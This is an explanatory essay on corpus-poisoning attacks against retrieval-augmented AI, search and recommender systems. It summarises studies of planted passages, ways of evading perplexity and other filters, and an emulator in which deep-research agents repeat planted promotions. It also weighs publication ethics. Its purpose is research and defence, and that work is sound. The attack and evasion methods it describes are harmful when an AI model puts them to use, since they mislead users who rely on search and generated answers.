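# Publishing attacks on AI search and recommendation systems: weighing misuse and choosing safeguards

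## How text can fool search, question-answering and recommendation systems

Search engines, question-answering systems and recommenders select a few items to show people from a very large collection, called the corpus. When the corpus comes from the open web, strangers wrote most of it and can change parts of it. Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a corpus, or editing existing ones, so that a system retrieves or repeats content an attacker has chosen. Spammers have long gamed search rankings, but many systems now judge relevance with neural networks, which can give high scores to text that no person would find relevant. A language model also often condenses the results into one written answer, so the reader may never see the source page.

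### One query, from corpus to answer

Suppose someone asks a question-answering system how to descale a kettle. A language model alone would answer from what it learned in training. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first looks up documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, divide such a system into a corpus, a retriever and a language model. Deployed systems usually have more stages, as Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, and the extra stages matter.

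Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, and an encoder (a neural network trained for the purpose) converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, an encoder converts it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that selects documents for a query, compares the question's vector with those of the chunks and keeps the closest, perhaps twenty. A retriever that works this way is called a dense retriever. Older keyword search scores documents by the words they share with the query, and the formula BM25 is the standard example.

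In the next step, re-ranking, a slower model scores each remaining chunk together with the question and reorders the shortlist. It tends to favour passages that answer the question. The top few go into the language model's prompt along with the question and the operator's instructions, and the model writes its reply from them.

A recommender usually has no typed question, so it scores items such as products or videos against a record of what a person has clicked, bought or rated. If the score depends on descriptions or reviews, whoever writes that text has some influence over what other people see.

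### A toy similarity score

One common way to compare two vectors is the inner product: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. In symbols,

sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) = ‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(p)‖ × cos θ,

where E(q) and E(p) are the vectors of the query and the passage, the double bars denote a vector's length, and θ is the angle between the two. Real vectors have hundreds of entries with no tidy meaning. For a toy version, take two: how much a text concerns kettles, and how much it concerns cleaning. Let the descaling question have the vector (1, 2).

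| Passage | Vector | Inner product with the question | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine descaling advice | (1, 2) | 5 | 1.00 |
| Kettle buying guide | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| Planted string of words | (3, 3) | 9 | 0.95 |

The planted string outscores the genuine advice by 9 to 5 because its vector is long, and it need not contain any advice itself. It also scores 9 for "which kettle is easiest to clean?", whose vector is (2, 1), while the buying guide, a perfect match, scores 5. Cosine similarity ignores length and puts the genuine advice back on top, but the planted string still comes second, so a retriever that keeps twenty chunks would include it.

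In a real attack, a program searches for a sequence of words whose vector scores well against many queries at once. The result is usually gibberish, which another language model can often flag by its high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to that model.

### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and observe the responses. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

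Papers use "black-box" and "white-box" differently. In Zou and colleagues' work, a black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, while a white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters but has no access to the language model or the corpus. Anyone comparing success rates therefore has to check what access each experiment gave the attacker. White-box access is plausible because many retrievers are free to download. Zou and colleagues point to ChatRTX, a RAG product from NVIDIA whose default retriever is public.

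However much attackers know about a system, they need some way to get text into its corpus. NIST calls this resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that a system will take in when it runs. An attacker can create a new document, for instance by putting up a website or posting fake news, or edit an existing page on Wikipedia or a forum. Inside a company, an employee might do either.

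In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how an ordinary contributor could hide an existing page from search by adding a few words to it, without knowing the retriever, the rest of the corpus or the queries people will type. They used a freely available stand-in model to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to each page, then tested the altered pages on seven retrievers built on language models. Six of the seven found noticeably fewer of the relevant pages, but the effect was modest. For instance, the share of relevant pages that Qwen1.5-7B placed in its top 25 results fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. Re-ranking cannot recover a page that misses the shortlist, because the re-ranker only processes shortlisted pages. Promoting a page was much harder than hiding one. Reversing the method raised the chance of a randomly chosen page appearing in the top 50 only from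 0.2% to 0.6%.

### The 2023 starting case

Much of this research goes back to *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Earlier attacks on text retrieval mostly made small edits to a passage to shift its rank for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues aimed to plant a small set of passages that would be retrieved for a wide range of queries the attacker had never seen.

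The researchers used two public collections, Natural Questions (about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million passages). For each retriever, they optimised 50-token passages on a set of training queries, added them to the corpus, and tested them on separate queries. The attack succeeded on a query if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. It was a white-box attack because the optimisation needed access to the retriever's internals.

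With Contriever, an unsupervised retriever (trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages), a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of test queries on Natural Questions and 75.2% on MS MARCO. Ten passages raised those figures to 98.1% and 92.2%. Supervised retrievers, which are trained on labelled pairs, were more resistant. On Natural Questions, ten passages succeeded on 14.7% of queries with the retriever ANCE and 3.8% with one version of DPR, though they still succeeded on 52.5% with a supervised version of Contriever. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the Natural Questions test queries for every one of these retrievers.

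The planted passages also worked on subjects they were not optimised for. Fifty passages optimised against Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of queries in a collection of financial questions. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage open with a fixed line of misinformation, ten passages were still retrieved for 59.6% of queries.

The passages rarely worked on other models. Their success rate was below 0.5% between closely related retrievers and zero between different families, and they never fooled BM25. An attacker would therefore need to know which retriever the target runs and have a copy of it, which narrows the finding considerably. Much of the attack's success against Contriever came from vector length, as in the toy example. When the team capped vector length, the success rate of 50 passages on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's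 ordinary top-20 accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%.

### Newer retrievers

Many of the strongest retrievers are now built on large language models instead of the smaller encoder models of 2023. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They also added a third collection, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of test queries for which a planted document reached the top 20 when the attacker planted 50 documents and had full access to the model.

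| Retriever | Built on | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Encoder model | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | Encoder model | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | Language model | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | Language model | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | Language model | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | Language model | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
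| GTE | Language model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The newer models are harder to poison in this way, but they vary widely, and a retriever that looks safe on one collection (Linq on MS MARCO) can fail on another. Larger models seem to be harder to poison. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. GTE resists the attack well, but nobody outside its developer can say why because the details of its training are not public.

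Attacks still rarely transferred between models, with documents made for one retriever working on another less than 1% of the time for every pair and every collection. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues caution against concluding too much from this, because they did not test an attacker who first builds a close imitation of the target and optimises against it. They consider this an open threat. In the page-hiding experiment, an attack developed on a stand-in model did have a small effect on the target.

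A bigger limitation of these reassuring figures is that they cover only gibberish tuned to a particular model. An attacker who writes a plausible, readable passage on the right topic may not need access to the model.

### From a retrieved passage to a wrong answer

An attack on a search engine succeeds if a planted result ranks near the top. In a RAG system, according to Zou and colleagues, a planted text must be retrieved for the target question and must then lead the language model to the attacker's answer. Gibberish of the kind used in 2023 can be retrieved but does not steer the answer, so Zou and colleagues produced meaningful text, aimed at one question at a time. In their black-box setting, with five planted texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of target questions from Natural Questions. They may have chosen five so that the planted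 texts would outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, since *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that attacks of this type work only when they do.

That 97% was measured on a system without chunking or re-ranking. Nie and colleagues added both stages and reran three published attacks, including PoisonedRAG, with six language models and three collections. The attacks' success rates fell from 84–96% to 12–37%. Chunking had split the planted text so no single piece contained the whole message, and the re-rankers ranked passages higher if they answered the question on their own.

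The ordinary stages of a pipeline are not reliable protection, because the attacks they stop are mostly ones designed without those stages in mind. Nie and colleagues went on to design an attack that accounted for chunking and re-ranking, and it succeeded between 89% and 96% of the time in the full pipeline. However, their main setting gives the attacker open models of the same general design as the target's, which not every attacker will have.

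### Dual use and misuse

An attacker could use a set of planted passages to flood a search engine, and the engine's operator could use the same passages to measure how easily that could happen. Knowledge or tools that can serve both harmful and protective ends are called dual-use. Misuse is the act of using published work to cause harm its authors did not intend. An attack paper is dual-use from its first draft, even if no one ever misuses it.

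Definitions of dual use differ. The European Union's covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, find this too narrow for language technology and define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, which makes it nearly a synonym for misuse. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, distinguish dual use, where the same technology has legitimate and illegitimate uses, from misuse, where malicious actors use published methods or code to cause harm.

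The separation is worth keeping for research on attacks. The checklist in *Thorny Roses* includes the question of whether the work could be used to manipulate people. As Lent and colleagues observe, the answer in security research is typically yes, so the question doesn't help distinguish dangerous papers from harmless ones. But the likelihood of misuse varies between papers, and researchers can estimate it. It depends, for example, on whether the attack needs a copy of the target's retriever and whether the planted text survives re-ranking.

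In 2023, Zhong and colleagues wrote that their attack could be misused, sketched possible defences, and put their code online. Anyone with a similar finding has to decide whether to publish it, in how much detail, and whom to tell beforehand. Operators of search engines, question-answering services and recommenders have to decide which safeguards to install and how to find out whether they work against someone who has read the same paper.

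## Checking whether another model would filter out the attack text

Some corpus poisoning attacks plant gibberish, which an operator could remove by running a second model over the corpus and deleting whatever reads as nonsense. People often cite this defense as reassurance, and if it worked against every attack, publishing one would carry little risk because an easy fix would already exist. How well the filter works depends on how the attacker produced the text and how many genuine documents the operator is willing to lose.

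### Where the gibberish comes from

The programs that optimise a planted passage swap words and keep the swaps that raise the passage's score with the target retriever. The score doesn't reward grammar. Retrievers built on BERT, a widely used encoder model, have a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 10²²⁴ different 50-token passages. Hardly any of those are sentences, so a search for the best score nearly always produces gibberish. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) gives the example "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". Adding a string like this to a message praising the villain of the Harry Potter books moves the message into the top results for various questions about the series.

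The retriever was trained on ordinary text, which didn't teach it how to score such a string. A high score is an accident of that model, and a model trained differently will give high scores to different strings. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) measured this in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, using texts that a target model wrongly treated as paraphrases of an unrelated sentence. Of their plainest attack texts, 64.5% still worked on a copy of the target that differed only in the random seed used for training, but none worked on RoBERTa, which was pretrained differently.

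A language model is a natural choice for the second model because it is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. It therefore assigns low probabilities to word orders that rarely occur in real writing.

### Perplexity

The usual way to turn those probabilities into a single number is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it, the sum runs over all N tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. Take two four-token texts with invented probabilities.

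| Token | Ordinary phrase: p | log p | Planted string: p | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Mean of log p | | −1.15 | | −6.91 |
| Perplexity | | about 3.2 | | 1,000 |

A perplexity of 3.2 corresponds to a choice among about three equally likely tokens at each step, and a perplexity of 1,000 to a choice among a thousand. A perplexity filter removes every text above a set threshold, so any threshold between 3.2 and 1,000 would remove the text at 1,000 and keep the one at 3.2.

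Because the formula takes an average, the score depends on how much text is included. Suppose a page has 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by ten odd ones with a perplexity of 1,000. The whole page has a perplexity of about 29, which most filters would let through. An operator who relies on perplexity therefore has to score short stretches of text instead of whole pages. The operator also has to set a separate threshold for each language model and each kind of document, because models score the same text differently and genuine text varies a great deal.

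### A small error rate in a large corpus

A filter's detection rate is the share of attack texts it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine texts it wrongly removes. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 passages, 100 of which are attacks, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 90 attacks and misses 10. It also removes 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine passages, so fewer than 1% of the passages it removes are attacks. An operator could send flagged passages to a person instead of deleting them, but someone would have to read 10,089 passages to find 90 attacks.

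For half of the removed passages to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one genuine passage in 11,000. Few experiments are large enough to measure a rate that low. If a filter flags none of 1,000 genuine texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the standard 95% bound, which would mean removing about 3,000 genuine passages from this corpus.

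The example also favors the filter, because attackers may need far fewer than 100 passages per million. Ben-Tov and Sharif got results with ten planted passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. The same filter would remove nine of the planted passages and about 88,000 genuine ones.

### What a perplexity filter caught in 2020

Song and colleagues attacked models for four tasks: recognising paraphrases, searching news articles, suggesting chat replies and picking out summary sentences. They had full access to each target model. Some of their attack texts were nonsense optimised only for the target's score, some were nonsense also steered towards low perplexity, and some looked more like natural sentences. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each kind of attack text, they chose the perplexity threshold that discarded 90% of the attack texts and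 counted how many genuine texts it also discarded. The table gives this false positive rate in per cent.

| Attack text | Paraphrases (news) | Paraphrases (Quora questions) | News search | Chat replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain nonsense | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Nonsense with lowered perplexity | 47.5 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 76.5 | 52.8 |
| Natural-looking text | 94.9 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 93.8 | 59.8 |

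Filtering works fairly well against plain nonsense but fails against natural-looking text. Even when the filter has to catch only 80% of natural-looking attacks, it discards between 10.9% and 89.2% of genuine texts. In the corpus of a million passages, even the best figure for natural-looking text (13.7%) would mean deleting nearly 137,000 genuine passages to catch 90 attacks. The 0.8% figure for plain nonsense in news search would still mean deleting about 8,000.

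At the time, natural-looking attack text was less effective than nonsense. In the news-search test, Song and colleagues inserted attack sentences into irrelevant articles that had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. Nonsense sentences moved 49.9% of these articles into the top ten, while natural-looking ones moved 12.3%. An author writing in 2020 could reasonably have argued that a filter would force attackers to use a weaker attack.

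The middle row of the table also weakens the reassurance, but for a different reason. Those texts were even less readable than the plain nonsense, yet the filter had trouble catching them, because perplexity measures how predictable a text is and predictable text need not make sense. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect of this kind in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*. Their attack produces documents that are useless to a reader. A language model classified them as not answering the user's question in at least 94% of cases. Their average perplexity ranged from 159 to 522 across six collections, compared with about 6,000 to 59,500 for texts from HotFlip, an older word-swapping method that was about as good at getting documents retrieved.

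An average perplexity of 159 may not be low enough to pass a filter. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) show the overlap with genuine documents only for Quora, a collection of short questions of about 11 words each. Short texts give a language model little context to predict from, so genuine questions can have high perplexities too. The attack text might still stand out among longer documents.

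### An attacker who knows about the filter

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Song and colleagues argued that anyone proposing a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. This assumption is plausible for text filters. Many language models that could serve as filters are free to download, so an attacker can test a passage privately before planting it. Attackers can also learn what to prepare for from a paper that names perplexity filtering as the remedy. Operators never see the attacks that get past the filter, so a log with few detections is weak evidence that the filter works.

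Ben-Tov and Sharif tested similar filters. Their attacker wants to promote a message for queries about one subject, has full access to the retriever, and plants ten passages. The researchers set each filter's threshold at the highest value found among genuine passages, so that it would flag none of them. This avoids the base-rate problem, but a single garbled document in the genuine collection is enough to raise the threshold for everything else.

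A perplexity filter of this kind stopped the plain version of the attack on the retriever E5. The two researchers then designed several versions to get past the filter. The perplexities of the new texts fell within the range of genuine passages, and all the versions kept most of their success.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a different filter on a version of Contriever, where planted passages benefit from long vectors. It removed passages whose vectors were longer than any genuine one and, like the perplexity filter, stopped the plain attack. A version adapted to this filter still got a planted passage into the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for older attack methods. This breach is real but small, and they describe a trade-off in which shorter vectors weaken the attack. Long vectors are part of the reason the attack works on this retriever, whereas the odd wording caught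 by the perplexity filter is mostly a by-product that the attacker can do without. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that further work could improve the trade-off in the attacker's favour, so the 9.6% is better read as a minimum.

Security researchers learned to insist on testing against adaptive attackers after many defences failed in a neighbouring field, the protection of classifiers from inputs altered to cause mistakes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences accepted by leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented them all, cutting the defended models' accuracy well below what the original papers had reported. Nearly all of those papers had already included adaptive tests, but a common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what the new one required. Tramèr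 and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different strategies, so their thirteen-out-of-thirteen result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. They also say that some of the underlying techniques may have merit. An adapted attack that gets past a text filter shows that the filter can be evaded. But if researchers try only one adaptation and the filter blocks it, they may not have tried hard enough, and readers can judge this only if the paper describes what they tried.

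### Attack text that reads normally

More recent attacks often need no adaptation, because a passage written by a large language model is fluent by default, and fluent prose has low perplexity.

Studies of such text usually report a score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose three genuine passages have perplexities of 12, 20 and 45, and three attack passages have 15, 30 and 900. The attack passage has the higher perplexity in six of the nine possible pairs of one attack and one genuine passage, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Because the score covers all possible thresholds and doesn't reflect how rare attacks are, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless on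 a large corpus.

Three papers checked whether perplexity would have exposed their attacks. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied planted passages that make an automated fact-checker reverse its verdict on a claim. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied documents that lead a RAG system to reply fluently without answering the question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, 2026) studied short promotional texts in forum threads and similar pages, which AI research agents then repeat in their reports.

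| Study | Collection | Genuine texts | Attack texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fact-checking passages | 900 per collection | 100 per collection | 0.23 |
| Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues | Natural Questions | 495 | 275 | 0.548 |
| Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues | HotpotQA | 477 | 236 | 0.760 |
| Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues | FiQA (financial questions) | 488 | 275 | 0.197 |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Search-result snippets | 300 | 300 | 0.675 at best |

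In the last row, the poisoned snippets had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so the AUROC of 0.675 makes sense only if low perplexity counted as suspicious. The averages and spreads that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report fit that reading. An ordinary filter, which removes text with high perplexity, would have scored about 0.325 on the same snippets. It would have tended to remove genuine forum posts and keep the planted promotion.

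They also tried two other measures. The average rank of each token among the language model's predictions scored 0.615. Binoculars, a purpose-built detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two language models, scored 0.650. The poisoned snippets in this test were genuine snippets with a short planted text added at the end, so averaging may have hidden some of the signal, as in the page of 110 tokens above. But averaging can only shrink a difference, so it doesn't explain why the difference here was in the wrong direction.

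The most striking error rates come from Wu and colleagues, whose perplexity filter wrongly flagged over 60% of genuine passages and missed more than 80% of planted ones. Nobody can repeat the calculation exactly, because the paper names the tokenizer but not the language model that supplied the probabilities.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues used the same attack and the same scoring model, Llama-2-7B, for all three scores, so the differences show how much the result depends on the surrounding corpus. On Natural Questions, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The genuine passages averaged 29.0, with a standard deviation of 101.1. Here, an AUROC near 0.5 means that about as many genuine passages had higher perplexity than the planted documents as had lower.

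The filter did best on HotpotQA, where the average scores were almost identical, at 13.3 for genuine passages and 13.1 for planted ones. Most genuine passages must have scored lower than the planted documents, while a few very odd ones pulled the genuine average up. A filter would have to remove those odd genuine passages before it removed any planted documents. According to Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, any threshold that caught the planted documents would also have flagged many genuine ones.

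On FiQA, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine passages, averaging 11.4 against 20.1 (lower is more fluent). The nonsense documents from the 2025 attack by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged 159 on the same collection, so they would probably have been easy to spot among genuine passages. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different scoring models.

All of these results come from people presenting an attack, who chose the detectors themselves and have a reason to show that the attack evades them. The scoring models they name are also old and small by current standards. A newer model might detect more attacks, but there is no obvious reason why its perplexity scores would be better at this, because a model that predicts ordinary prose more accurately will also predict well-written misinformation more accurately.

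### Why a score below 0.5 is hard to turn around

The operator could reverse a detector with an AUROC of 0.23, so that it flags the most predictable texts, and get an AUROC of 0.77. But the reversed detector would have several problems as a filter.

One problem is that reversing the filter would remove many genuine documents. If Wu and colleagues' filter missed over 80% of attacks and flagged over 60% of genuine passages, reversing it at the same threshold would catch over 80% of attacks and flag up to 40% of genuine passages. In the corpus of a million, that could mean removing 400,000 genuine passages to catch about 80 attacks. FiQA looks a little better. Its reversed score would be 0.803, and since the planted documents cluster so tightly, roughly a fifth of the genuine passages must be more predictable than a typical planted one. A threshold set at the predictability of a typical planted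 document would catch about half of the attacks and remove about 200,000 genuine passages per million.

A reversed filter, which removes predictable text, would remove good writing too, because genuine texts with low perplexity tend to be clear, conventional and well edited. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn that on FiQA such a filter would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. It would also catch AI-generated text, accurate or not, and many honest writers now use language models. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 estimate that roughly 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text.

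The operator has to know in advance whether to reverse the filter. For the same attack, reversing it would raise the score on FiQA from 0.197 to 0.803 but lower the score on HotpotQA from 0.760 to 0.240. A researcher with labelled examples can see immediately which direction works better, but an operator usually has no labelled attacks, and the next attacker may write differently anyway. A reversed filter would also let through gibberish, which an ordinary filter catches.

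An operator could filter out both the most and the least predictable texts. On Natural Questions this would have achieved little, because the planted documents were in the middle of the range. To remove them, the operator would have had to delete the most typical passages in the collection.

### Detectors that look for something else

Perplexity is a crude test, and a model trained to recognise manipulation might do better. Wu and colleagues tried FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, on 500 planted and 500 genuine passages. It labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. They did not train it further on passages of this type, so the test doesn't show how well a tailored detector would work. They also compared how many words the retrieved passages had in common, on the theory that a planted passage would differ from its neighbours. Planted passages overlapped with each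 other about as much as genuine ones did, and sometimes more.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues ran standard safety classifiers, which flagged essentially nothing. These classifiers look for harmful content and refusals, and an evasive answer to a factual question is neither harmful in the usual sense nor a refusal. The result is a reason not to assume that an existing safety filter covers this kind of attack.

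A dedicated detector would need training examples of both planted and genuine posts. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov say that no such dataset exists for user-generated content. They add that a detector would always lag behind new styles of promotion and would wrongly flag real users who happen to mention a product. An operator can also have a large language model judge each passage. This costs more, but the model at least examines what the text says.

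A false recommendation and a sincere one can have identical wording. When they do, no detector that sees only the text can tell them apart, so an operator needs other evidence, such as who posted the recommendation and whether independent sources agree.

### What an author can claim

A perplexity filter is reassuring when the attacker runs a published word-by-word optimisation method unchanged and the operator actually uses the filter and has tuned it to its own documents. Some people who misuse published code will not know how to modify it, so a filter that stops them is worth having. Even then, the operator must either block some genuine text or set a threshold so lenient that an adapted attack can pass.

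It covers neither nonsense that an attacker has optimised to get past the filter nor readable text. Readable text matters more for the decision to publish because it takes less skill to produce and a RAG system can repeat its message to users. A filter also has to be installed to protect anyone, and an author usually cannot tell from outside whether it is.

An ethics statement should report a test of a filter rather than predict that existing filters would catch the attack, since the author has not examined those systems. It should name the language model used for scoring, the collection, the share of attack texts removed and the share of genuine texts lost. For example, an author might write that a GPT-2 filter set to flag 0.5% of genuine passages in MS MARCO removed 95% of the attack passages in the form released. The statement should also say whether anyone tried to adapt the attack to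 the filter, how, and with what result. If nobody tried, the claim applies only to people who use the attack as published.

Ben-Tov and Sharif list perplexity filtering among the limits of their attack and say in the same passage that attackers can get round it, with experiments to support both points. Other papers may be less even-handed, since an author benefits from reporting in the results section that an attack evades detection and in the ethics statement that it is easy to detect. A reviewer can compare the two sections. If the attack text is readable and the paper's own detectors scored near or below 0.5, the author can't cite a filter as a safeguard and has to justify publication on other grounds.

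## Testing an attack on a deployed system without harming its users

An attack that succeeds in the laboratory may not work on a system that people use. Researchers can test this in four ways, listed from least to most risky: attacking a local copy, running the real software but altering what it receives from the web, publishing harmless pages about invented things, and planting false text about real topics where the public will read it. The riskier tests cover more of the real system, but they don't always produce better evidence.

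### A local copy

Researchers can test an attack on a local copy by downloading a retriever, a corpus and a language model to their own computers, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2023 with retrievers and corpora. Nobody outside the laboratory sees the output. The researchers can inspect every stage, repeat the attack thousands of times and change one thing at a time, so they can show how the attack works and which stage stops it.

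Results from a copy are misleading when the copy lacks something the deployed system has. For instance, the attacks that Nie and colleagues reran mostly failed once the pipeline included chunking and re-ranking. A downloaded corpus also omits an obstacle that attackers face on the open web, where planted text reaches the language model only if a commercial search engine retrieves it.

### An emulator between the agent and the web

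Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches to answer one question and write a report with citations. In the Cornell Tech study by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, the attacker looks for a page that anyone can add to and that repeatedly appears in searches on a topic, then posts promotional text there.

To test this without posting anything, the team built an emulator called GEOSTORM, which sits between an agent and its search engine. The agent searches as usual, and the search engine returns real results. If the target page is among them, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to the end of the content returned for that page, then passes everything on to the agent. Otherwise, the agent gets the results unchanged, so the attacker gains nothing on a question for which the real search engine would not have returned the page.

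The researchers began with 230 questions on topics where people often rely on forum advice and where manipulation could do harm. A language model rephrased each question in ten ways, and variants for different cities and products brought the total to 4,334. The team then drew 11 topics at random from this set, with 176 questions in total. The topics include how to cancel Xfinity internet service, where to eat Mexican food near Austin, which dating app suits divorced men over 50 and which cryptocurrency to buy. Because the team chose the original topics for their exposure to this kind of attack, the results don't represent web questions in general.

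Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions. They searched Google through a service called Serper and wrote reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each agent and topic, the team targeted the user-generated page that had come up most often in unaltered runs. The planted text was about 13 words and promoted something that doesn't exist. In one run, Co-STORM recommended an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca alongside real ones in Austin and cited the altered Reddit thread.

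The table shows the results when the emulator altered one page per topic. A run is one agent answering one question, and it is exposed if the agent received the altered text.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed runs, as % of all runs | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Reports naming the invented thing, as % of exposed runs | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| Reports naming the invented thing, as % of all runs | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |

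### From exposed runs to all runs

The paper's headline figure, 38–51%, comes from the middle row. The abstract describes it as the share of generated reports that cite the planted content, but the results section defines it as the share of exposed runs in which the report names the invented thing. A user of one of these agents faces the lower rate in the bottom row.

For Co-STORM the calculation is

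Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

Out of 1,000 runs, about 606 would receive the altered text, and about 307 of those would end in a report that names the invented thing. Those 307 would be the only reports to name it, because no report did so without receiving the altered text. If the team had used a real restaurant, some reports would have recommended it even without the attack, and the team would have needed to separate those from the attack's successes.

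Measuring retrieval and repetition separately also shows where an attack fails. On the original supplement topics (building muscle and losing weight), the agents almost never retrieved a suitable page, so how often they would repeat planted text hardly mattered. On cryptocurrency, the agents did receive the text but named the invented coin in at most 30% of exposed runs. They named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of exposed runs, but that topic had only 11 questions, so the percentages are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model has more reason to doubt an unknown currency than an unknown towing service.

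The emulator's exposure figure may be too high because GEOSTORM always put the planted text into the search snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a result. By default the agents saw only this snippet, so the planted text made up roughly a third of what they read from that page. A real search engine selects its own extract and could easily leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread.

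The team therefore also gave the agents whole threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end, and altered three pages per topic instead of one. Diluting the planted text weakened the attack, but between 29.7% and 52.5% of exposed runs still produced a mention, which came to 18.3–30.7% of all runs.

Both versions omit some steps of a real attack. For example, a moderator might delete the comment before the search engine indexes it, and the team did not measure how often that happens. Each such step would reduce the rate further. If, hypothetically, half of all planted comments survived long enough to be indexed, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 15%. The emulated attacker also had good information, because the researchers chose each target page by watching the agents' own searches on the same questions. Someone attacking an open-source agent could do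 the same, but someone attacking a commercial agent could not see its searches.

The researchers made the attack harder by always putting the planted text last, which they consider the worst position for it. Using GPT-4o-mini may have helped or hindered the attack, because a stronger model might be more likely to reject an unfamiliar name or better at working it into a report.

### 460 questions about supplements

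After forum moderators reported similar spam, Zhang and colleagues used the emulator on a subject where a live test would have been dangerous. They collected 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements, peptides and self-experimentation, keeping those about compounds with little or no good evidence of benefit. The simulated attack was meant to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist.

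Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%). It cited the text in 97 of those runs and named the invented compound in 46. That is 46.5% of the 99 runs, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, but only 10% of all runs. The overall rate was two-thirds lower than in the main experiment because Co-STORM received the text less often.

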